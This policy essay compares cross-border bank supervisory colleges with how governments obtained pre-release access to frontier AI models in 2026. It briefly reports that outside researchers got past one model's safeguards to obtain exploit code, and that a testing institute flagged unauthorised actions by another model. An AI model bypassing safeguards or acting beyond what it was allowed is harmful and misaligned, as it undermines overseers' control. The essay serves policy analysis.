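Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer whose supervisors in the two countries had cooperated for years. At the end of September 2008, its customers and other banks were pulling their money out. On 28 September, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion to save the group. The withdrawals continued, and on 3 October the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, which broke up the group. The Basel Committee reviewed the case in 2010 and found that the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had assessed the same situation differently and disagreed about its urgency. This is weak evidence of withholding, but it suggests that two supervisors who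 have cooperated for years can have the same figures and still disagree about what to do.

The Icelandic case looks worse. In February 2008 the governors of Iceland's central bank privately warned ministers that the country's three big banks were in grave danger. In May the central bank still described the financial system as broadly sound in a published report. At the end of that month one of the three banks, Landsbanki, began taking savings from Dutch customers under the name Icesave, as it had done in Britain since 2006. Because it operated through branches, Icelandic supervisors were responsible for monitoring its solvency, and British and Dutch supervisors had to rely largely on what the Icelandic supervisors told them. That summer British supervisors tried to get the British deposits moved into a subsidiary that they could supervise themselves, but they had not succeeded by early October,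 when all three banks collapsed.

Nout Wellink, president of the Dutch central bank at the time, later accused the Icelandic authorities of misleading him about Landsbanki's condition. He was defending his own institution, which had allowed Icesave into the Netherlands. The private warning in February partly supports his accusation, because it shows that senior officials in Reykjavik were far more worried than they admitted. But those officials worked for Iceland's central bank, and a separate agency supervised the banks, so the warning does not show what that agency believed when it answered Dutch questions.

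According to D'Hulster (2012) in *Cross-border banking supervision*, the crisis confirmed that supervisors ignore how their decisions affect financial stability in other countries. She was particularly concerned about host countries where foreign banks dominate the financial system. The Vienna Initiative, a forum on banking in emerging Europe, noted in its observations on supervisory practice that some host supervisors were not even present at meetings.

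### Why a home supervisor understates the danger

Even a normally honest supervisor may shade the truth. In an invented example, a weak bank operates in a home country and one host country, and the authorities can close it now or keep it open. Keeping it open is worth 20 to the two countries together, whether or not it fails later, but a failure would cost them 100. Home gets 80% of the gain, because most of the jobs and lending are there, but bears only 40% of the loss.

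| | Home | Host | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping the bank open | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Loss if the bank fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Highest acceptable chance of failure | 40% | 6.7% | 20% |

The last row is the gain divided by the loss. The home supervisor prefers to keep the bank open if the chance of failure is below 40%, while the host supervisor wants it closed if the chance is above about 6.7%.

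Now suppose home knows that the true chance is 30%. It expects to gain 16 and lose 12 (30% of 40), so it is 4 better off with the bank open. The host would gain 4 and lose 18, leaving it 14 worse off. If the host knew this, it would act against the bank's local business, and we can assume that would bring down the whole bank. Home therefore has a reason to tell the host that the chance is 5%, because the host would then expect to come out 1 ahead and would do nothing.

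The host can work out that home would say "5%" at any true figure up to 40%, so it learns only that the figure is in that range. If every figure in the range is equally likely, the average is 20%, at which the host expects to lose 8. It should therefore act against the bank whenever home reassures it, even when the reassurance is true. If the true chance was 5%, the two countries lose a bank that was worth 15 to them.

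The home supervisor's silence isn't always bad for the two countries together. If the chance of failure is between 6.7% and 20%, a fully informed host would close a bank that is worth keeping open overall, so supervisors are sometimes right to fear that a colleague will overreact.

Cornelia Holthausen and Thomas Rønde modeled a general version of this problem in *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (2004). Each supervisor of a multinational bank cares only about its own country, and the supervisors communicate through "cheap talk", messages they can send freely and the receiver can't check. Unless the countries' interests match perfectly, the supervisors can't always make the closure decision that would be best for everyone, though they do better the closer those interests are. The bank can also exploit the difference in interests by spreading its investments across countries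 in a way that makes closure less likely.

One remedy is to penalize supervisors for bad reports. Schüler (2003), in *Incentive Problems in Banking Supervision*, judged that a single European supervisor would deal with the conflict between countries but might be politically unachievable. Failing that, he wanted explicit arrangements between national supervisors, enforced by penalties. Most supervisory colleges have no such penalties. A member that withholds information risks its reputation with the others, but the damage may not become apparent for years.

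### The same incentive with a frontier model

Suppose the example involves a frontier model instead of a bank. Releasing the model is again worth 20, and there is some chance of misuse that would cause harm of 100. Home still gets 80% of the gain, because the developer's profits arise there. But people can misuse a model anywhere, so suppose home bears only 25% of the harm and ten host countries share the rest equally. These figures are also invented.

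Home now favours release at any risk up to 64% (16 divided by 25). Each host gains 0.4 and bears 7.5 of the harm, so its limit is about 5.3%. The best limit for all eleven countries together is still 20%. Home now has a reason to understate the danger over a much wider range of risks than before.

The number of hosts creates a second problem. At a 30% risk, each host expects to lose 1.85 from the release. If a thorough test costs 3, no host will pay for one alone, even if the test were certain to stop the release. Together, the ten hosts expect to lose 18.5, far more than the test costs, so sharing the work may be worth something to them even if home is completely honest.

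The result depends heavily on who benefits. A foreign hospital that uses the model benefits, and so do its patients. If the hosts receive half the gain instead of a fifth, home's limit falls to 40% and each host's rises to about 13%. If most of a model's users live in the home country, home would also suffer more of the harm and should be more careful.

CAISI also earns nothing from a release, unlike the developer, and its testers may be willing to write an unflattering report. Pressure to soften it would come from the government above them, which cares about the industry's success and which critics already suspect of wanting to mute the center's findings. CAISI also can't stop a release. In the example, the home regulator makes that decision, but in practice the developer does, and the developer probably bears less of the harm than its country would.

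One of the Bank of England's reasons for silence is weaker for AI models, though. News that a bank is in trouble can cause it to fail, but disclosing a model's flaw doesn't make the flaw worse, and the developer may be able to fix it before release. Precise instructions for exploiting the flaw are dangerous, so an institute could reasonably withhold them while telling its partners that the flaw exists.

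Shifting all the testing to a tougher body wouldn't necessarily help. *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2013) models supervision shared by local and central supervisors. In the model, local supervisors are more lenient because they ignore some of the harm outside their jurisdiction, but banks have less reason to hide things from them. Using both can be best, with more weight on the central supervisor as cross-border effects grow. If developers behave like the banks in this model, they will tell CAISI things that they wouldn't tell the European Commission, and the Commission would then depend on CAISI to pass them on.

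### What colleges have improved

Cooperation between supervisors seems to make some banks safer. In a cross-country study summarised by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) found that more supervisory cooperation went with greater stability, but only at relatively small cross-border banks. The greater stability came from less risky assets rather than more capital. This makes sense, because a distant supervisor can read a capital ratio in a report but needs local help to judge the quality of the loans. The link between cooperation and stability was stronger where home and host supervision was strict and supervisors had better information to share.

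These are associations, and countries may choose to cooperate over banks that would have done well anyway. Risk may also move elsewhere. Data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, suggest that banking groups tend to place more of their lending in subsidiaries that no cooperation agreement covers. The lack of an effect at the largest banks is discouraging for anyone designing a college for frontier models. The study attributes it to large banks being complex and expecting governments to rescue them. The leading AI developers are also complex, and governments increasingly depend on them.

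Supervisors describe colleges fairly positively. For the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015), members presented 13 case studies of colleges they led or attended. By March 2015, all but two of the banks officially listed as most important to the world's financial system had a college, and those two did very little international business. Supervisors described fuller exchanges of risk assessments and inspection plans, more contact between meetings and more useful presentations from the banks. They also said that personal trust mattered at least as much as legal agreements, and recommended sending the same people to meetings year after year.

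In one of the case studies, a home supervisor had been giving its wider college mostly public information, even though the members had signed confidentiality agreements. After several hosts told it frankly that this was of very little use to them, it started to share more, and the members came to trust each other more. These hosts could see the problem and complain about it, whereas a host that gets false reassurance in a crisis doesn't know that it has anything to complain about.

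The case studies are limited as evidence because most of the presenters were home supervisors describing their own colleges, and the Committee was collecting their experience, not judging whether each college worked. Even so, the presenters reported that the improvement was mostly inside core colleges. Hosts outside the core wanted to know what the core had discussed. Supervisors exchanged most of their information just before and after meetings, and in rare cases an authority had withheld information despite having signed an MoU. Preparing for a crisis was hardest. Many supervisors said it was difficult even to keep the other members informed in an emergency, because they had to act quickly and keep the matter secret.

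The Basel Committee followed this up with surveys for its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017). Both home and host supervisors reported improvements, but hosts were consistently less enthusiastic. When asked about the information they received, hosts tended to answer "agree" where home supervisors answered "strongly agree". The gap was wider on crises. Many hosts said that home supervisors had not made clear what they expected of them, and most hosts rated their own contribution to crisis discussions as limited or nonexistent. Most home supervisors that ran both a college and a crisis management group had no formal procedure for passing information from one to the other.

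There is decent evidence that supervisory colleges improve routine knowledge. Members learn how the bank works, what the other supervisors are planning, and whom to call. But there is hardly any evidence that colleges get a supervisor to share bad news when sharing it would hurt its own country. Surveys of supervisors in normal years couldn't provide much evidence of this, since supervisors are unlikely to report having misled a colleague.

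A bank's supervisory college can go for years without a crisis, which gives its members time to get used to being frank about small things. An institute that tests an AI model before release, however, gets its results when the developer is about to launch, so the stakes of a bad result are high from the start. Institutes that want to practise sharing bad news might do better to begin with models that are already public, because a few extra days of argument would hurt the developer less.

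## Which governments had access to new models in 2026

An EU supervisory college starts its year by mapping the bank it supervises. Institutes that want to share access to frontier models would similarly need to know which governments already have access, who granted it and who could withdraw it. The 2026 record is incomplete. Some of it comes from published orders and on-the-record statements by officials and companies. The rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the White House contradicted at least one of their accounts.

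### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to selected organisations to use for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic also briefed the US and British governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

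The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview that month. In the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, the model completed 22 steps on average and the next best model 16, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed both of the institute's simulated networks, including one that no earlier model had completed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos by then, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. At this stage Anthropic was choosing which governments got access.

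On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for US government access to "covered frontier models". The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model "to other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or clearance.

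The 30-day window ends when trusted partners get access, although several news reports described it as ending at public release. The order does not mention foreign governments, so a foreign institute could at best count as a trusted partner and get access after the US agencies. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model ready 45 days before its public release and plans to give it to partners 15 days before. US agencies could have the first 30 days to themselves, and a British or Japanese institute on the partner list would get the last 15. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, the foreign institute could start at the same time as the US agencies or even earlier.

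### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after the order. Both are the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was released, in collaboration with the US government, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

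Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls also covered foreign governments. A British government tester therefore needed a licence, just as a Chinese company did. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the directive.

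The administration's reasons come mostly from an unnamed official who spoke to Axios. Another company had claimed it could get past the safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders could check the results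 fairly easily because the tests included other companies' models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Commerce then eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In the letter granting permission, which Axios saw, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30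 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, but Mythos 5, the less restricted model, was not, although it no longer needed an export licence. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government about which international partners could have it. Foreign access to Mythos 5 now depended on an informal understanding, which a foreign government can't read or challenge.

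### Whether testing a model from abroad is an export

The directive's legal basis was shaky. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, Washington can legally block a foreign institute from testing it. Otherwise, Washington may have to rely on asking or pressuring the developer to refuse access.

Commerce cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown saw no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

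US export rules also cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even within the United States. But a person who sends a question to a model sees only the answer, not the source code or the weights (the trained parameters). In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

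Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical, because the rules on release to foreigners in the United States leave out compiled programs, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, recover source code from them. It accepts that handing over the weights probably would be a release. So a foreign institute would give Washington a better legal ground for refusing if it asked to run a model on its own computers, even though that might be more secure from the institute's point of view.

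An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never rule on the directive.

Commerce also acted alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign institute could have excellent relations with Commerce's CAISI and still lose its access because of a letter from another part of the department.

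### Requests to developers from June to August

While Commerce was easing its order on Anthropic, the White House obtained a similar limit from OpenAI without an order. Two of its offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said that the model had abilities like those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

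OpenAI confirmed the main point on 26 June. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives could not share how the White House decided. The company hoped to add some international partners the following week. It objected publicly that the process kept its best tools from defenders and "global partners", and said it should not become the "long-term default". It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. Nobody has pointed to a law that made the request binding, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose all its customers for two new models, so refusing would have been risky.

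A White House official told Gold only that the government was collaborating with the developers (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Gold also found that companies were unsure who was in charge, because one demand had come from Commerce and the other from the White House.

In July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the US government would approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarised the report and a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. The official said companies take part voluntarily. Another statement, in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, said the timing and scope of releases rested "entirely with the companies".

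Both accounts could be accurate. A company can formally make the final decision and still clear every name with Washington beforehand, as OpenAI admitted doing in June. The distinction matters in practice to a foreign government only because nobody in Washington has to sign a refusal, so that government could spend weeks finding out whether the company or the White House was causing the delay.

On 4 August White House officials met the main developers to settle the review process. The officials planned to review only closed models, whose weights developers keep private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this limit to three anonymous people familiar with the discussions. The June order's 60-day deadline had passed on 1 August without a public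 announcement, and the framework that followed is still unpublished.

The exemption for open-weight models probably has to do with competition from China. It also leaves foreign governments with less protection, because they still need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model before release and can't count on an American review having caught any problems.

### The EU's wait for Mythos 5

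On 10 September, the European Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it. ENISA is based in Greece and is separate from the AI Office. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP story, also reports that Brussels had been negotiating for this access. Selected partners had by then had the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

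The export controls explain only a small part of the delay. They were in force for 18 of the 93 days between the launch on 9 June and Regnier's announcement. ENISA may have received the model a little before the announcement, but most of the wait came after Commerce had dropped the licence requirement. During that time Anthropic was coordinating its international partners with the US government and negotiating with Brussels. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability, which was also why Brussels wanted it. Neither side has explained publicly how much of the delay came from the coordination and how much from the negotiations.

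Regnier also said that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The agency therefore got one American company's models sooner than another's under the same US administration. The reason could be a difference between the companies. It could also be a difference between the models, because Commerce had singled out Mythos 5 in June and that model's partner version lacked some of the usual safeguards.

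There is no public sign that the Commission used or threatened to use its power to restrict models in order to get access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The announcement was about ENISA, whose job is cybersecurity, so the AI Office may not be able to use the same access to check whether Anthropic was complying with the law.

### The UK's lost and restored access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the UK's AISI test it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Comparable US organisations did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute had not had the model.

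AISI could still test Fable 5.1, which is generally available and built on the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards. But Fable 5.1 blocks much of what a tester of hacking ability needs to see, and outsiders can use it only once it is on sale. In earlier evaluations, testers had worked with unfinished safeguards and data from Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic had changed its defences as a result, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

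On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and promised to widen access as quickly as possible, in coordination with the government.

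The phrase "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release. US agencies may always have gone first and finished in time, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. The order of events is also unclear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but the instruction became public more than three weeks after the launch, and the public accounts don't give its exact date.

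Even less is certain about the models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, suggested that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were also kept from AISI. He relied on Politico's report of the general request, and neither company had answered his questions when the article appeared.

The American argument has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is useful to defenders who have it before attackers do, and each additional holder adds some risk of a leak. But Britain's hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as America's, and they need time to patch it too. Although Washington asked only to go first, a government that goes second can't test the model before release if the developer releases it as soon as the US agencies have finished.

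The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the record that AISI would keep its pre-release access and that Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, mentions lobbying by Narayan and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers covered.

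Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Nobody in the US government has publicly explained the change, so it's hard to judge what would bring the restriction back. The change might have been a favour to an ally, or US agencies might have finished patching what they were worried about.

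No further change to British access was known by early December. Anthropic has since produced another model in the series. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted organisations through the company's verification programmes, which security teams can apply to join. It is unclear whether AISI tested that model before release.

### Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

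No comparable public record exists for these six governments, and it isn't established whether any of them received a model before its release or a version with fewer safeguards. They may well have, since an institute can test a model under a private agreement and publish nothing, and OpenAI planned to include unnamed international partners for GPT-5.6. All except India belong to the international network of institutes, but membership doesn't show whether a government had early access. The June directive applied to the six as it did to Britain and the EU, and from 1 July their officials could use Fable 5 like anyone else.

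This uncertainty would be a problem for a shared arrangement. If Japan already has a private agreement with a developer, it might lose something by joining a group with common rules, and it might prefer to keep the agreement secret from the other members. An EU bank supervisor can look up which branches and subsidiaries a bank has, but institutes would have to start by telling each other what access they have, and some may have promised the developer to keep it confidential.

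### Why access was so uneven

Developers were the first to choose which governments had access. In April, Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public and to brief two governments, and no law required it to brief others. Anthropic also decided how much of a model's ability to put behind safeguards, which determined who could have the model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Testing skill probably helped Britain get onto such lists. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its tests on simulated networks gave Anthropic useful information about Mythos Preview. A government with three testers and no simulated networks has less to offer. AISI was presumably just as good at testing on 1 September as it had been in the spring, but it still missed out on Mythos 5.1. eWeek noted that AISI had flagged unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 some weeks earlier.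 The timing alone is poor evidence of retaliation, and the reason US officials gave was about American systems.

Security concerns overlap with both of these. Anthropic and the White House each gave the models' hacking ability as a reason for restricting them. The stated worry was about unpatched American computers, which a foreign institute can't fix. Whether a particular foreign institute can keep a model safe is a separate concern, and better security there could address it. There is no public evidence that anyone excluded AISI or ENISA because they might leak.

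Control by the developer's home government had the strongest effect on which governments got access, because it could override the other causes. In June, one department cut off every foreign user of two models within a day. In September, a request was apparently enough to stop a willing developer from giving a skilled institute access. Even a well-drafted agreement between institutes and developers would therefore not be enough. The US government would have to join it or at least promise not to interfere, and it has not yet made such a promise publicly.

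The table sets out the access that is on record. "Voluntary" means that the developer had no known legal duty to provide it.

| Government | Model | Date in 2026 | Level of access | Legal basis | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSA) | Mythos Preview | By May | In use at the agency | Terms not public | Probably Anthropic |
| United States (CAISI) | Fable 5 | June | Tests of the old and new safeguards | Voluntary agreement | Anthropic |
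| United Kingdom (AISI) | Mythos Preview | April and May | Tests of hacking ability | Voluntary | Anthropic, or the US through export controls |
| All foreign governments | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | None without a US licence | US export controls, on disputed grounds | The US Commerce Department, which imposed the block |
| European Union (ENISA) | OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra | Before 10 September | Access confirmed, details not public | Apparently voluntary | OpenAI or the US |
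| European Union (ENISA) | Mythos 5 | Confirmed 10 September | Testing, three months after the first partners | Negotiated with Anthropic | Anthropic or the US |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | Mythos 5.1 | Launched 1 September | None before release | No right to access | Anthropic withheld it; US officials had reportedly asked to test first |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | New models from US developers | From 12 October | Testing before release, according to the British government | Voluntary, with US consent | The developer or the US |
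| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Fable 5 | From 1 July | The public version; anything more is not established | Ordinary terms of use | Anthropic or the US |

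## Choosing the lead institute, the members and the order of testing

Institutes that wanted to share access to a frontier model would need someone to deal with the developer, a rule for who belongs, and a timetable that fits into the weeks before release. No group of governments has agreed on these for any frontier model, and nobody seems to have published a full plan for an AI counterpart to a supervisory college. But there are proposals for parts of such a college, and for larger bodies that might contain one.

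### Proposals for shared testing

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed plan. It describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would grow out of the network of institutes in five phases. The institutes would start by testing a new generation of models and sharing the results, at least confidentially. They would then set up secure ways to exchange data and news, such as when a company plans to start training a model. They might also specialise, with one institute studying the inner workings of models and another testing whether models help people with dangerous biology. In the third phase, governments would use the regular AI summits to turn the institutes' methods into common safeguards. Monitoring of companies would follow in the fourth phase, and trial inspections of data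 centres in the fifth.

Belfield expected companies to favour shared testing because they don't want to give each institute different access or go through repeated tests that yield the same evidence. That still seems right. Belfield also expected the institutes to want to share what they learned. They may well want to, but the White House's September request to let US agencies go first shows that the decision may not be theirs. To encourage countries to take part, Belfield would let only those with certified rules import the most advanced AI chips. This would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

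In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that officials supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks, with the power to read internal documents, interview staff and, if necessary, delay a release. This would give a college the strong home supervisor it now lacks. But Wills discusses how one government should oversee its own developers, so a college would still have to decide what obligations that government had to the others.

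The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group in which governments would settle disputes over AI export controls before they do further damage. It would handle disputes like the one over Fable 5 but wouldn't test models. The same article reports that, around the time of that dispute, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked the G7 leaders for a US-led coalition with binding rules, including rules on access to advanced models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A new international body would probably take years to set up, but a college could begin with a short agreement between three or four institutes if their governments and a developer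 were willing.

### Who should lead

The lead institute would ask the developer for the model, agree the dates, pass on the members' questions and collect their findings. A bank's home supervisor does most of this in banking, which makes CAISI the obvious lead for an American model. CAISI also has agreements with the main developers already, can test in classified facilities and is part of the government whose objections matter most.

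OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress give CAISI a permanent legal basis and, once the center has enough skilled staff, require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released publicly. CAISI would recommend changes and coordinate with international partners, but it couldn't block a release. A college led by this stronger CAISI could at least count on its lead having access to the model.

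The CAISI of 2026 is a weaker candidate. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million, a higher figure than the Associated Press gave, and thinks it needs at least $100 million. Sexton also points out that the June order against Fable 5 followed a complaint, not a systematic evaluation, and that the officials who received the complaint had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. Even if CAISI ran a college competently, a complaint to another office could therefore pre-empt its findings. Hosts might also doubt that CAISI was passing on all the bad news, as they might with a bank's home supervisor.

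The group could instead choose the most capable tester, which among government bodies is probably AISI. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with. In May, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share information, collaborate on testing and exchange staff (MLex, *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership*, 2026). Developers also benefit more from working with a strong tester.

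But a group that relied on AISI to obtain models would have missed Mythos 5.1, as AISI did. The whole group will also share the strongest institute's blind spots if that institute designs everyone's tests. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should check some results separately, even if this duplicates work.

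A rotating chair would be fairer, and the network has some experience of shared leadership. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Leadership of pre-release testing is harder to rotate, because the chair has to know the developer's engineers and have secure facilities ready. Anthropic launched models in its Mythos series about every ten weeks between April and September, so if the chair changed with every model, the company would have to start again with a new institute each time. Two-year terms would solve that, but each member of a group of five would then wait eight years between turns.

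The last option is a joint secretariat, a small permanent staff that answers to all the members. Belfield suggests one for the AI summits, to provide continuity and to check whether companies are keeping their promises. For a college, it could keep the calendar and the list of contacts, and record who received which model and when. But it would need funding, and it would have no testers and no government to back it if a developer stopped replying.

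These options can be combined. For American models, the most workable arrangement is probably for CAISI to lead, with AISI as permanent deputy and a secretariat of two or three people to keep the records. CAISI would organise the testing but would have no say over what the other members concluded. The deputy would step in if CAISI lost its staff or lost interest, which is a real possibility for a center without a permanent leader.

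### When the home institute can't or won't lead

A deputy is less useful when the home government is the obstacle. Replacing CAISI with AISI as lead would not have changed the June export controls or the September request, because an American developer has to deal with its own government whichever institute leads.

A written agreement could still make such a hold less open-ended if the home government promised that any hold would come from a named office, with a reason and an end date. The official quoted by Stan wanted time to secure American systems, and a government can set a deadline for that. During the hold, the deputy would run tests that needed no permission, such as those of the model's public version or its predecessor, and the members would have their tasks and computers ready for when it ended. Washington is unlikely to sign even this much, since it hasn't published the framework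 for its own testing.

For a Chinese developer, the home institute would be China's. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists China among the countries that have set up institutes since the network began, but China is not a member of the network. China also reviews models before release. In the newsletter *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, the commentator carvao describes that review as closely tied to control of information and content. If that is right, foreign governments might learn little about hacking from a Chinese test report.

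Host institutes would therefore have to lead. UK AISI and CAISI set a precedent when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Cooperation was presumably easier because neither government had a national developer to protect. But unless Chinese developers agree to share models early, a college would have to start work on the day of release.

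Open-weight models raise the same timing problem wherever they come from. After release, any institute can test one without permission or special security, so any of them can lead and any country can join. In one such test, described by UK AISI, the network's members from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two standard sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode, on two open models. They matched their settings first so that the results would be comparable. This was good practice for a college, but it didn't include the hardest part, getting access to a model that its developer hasn't released.

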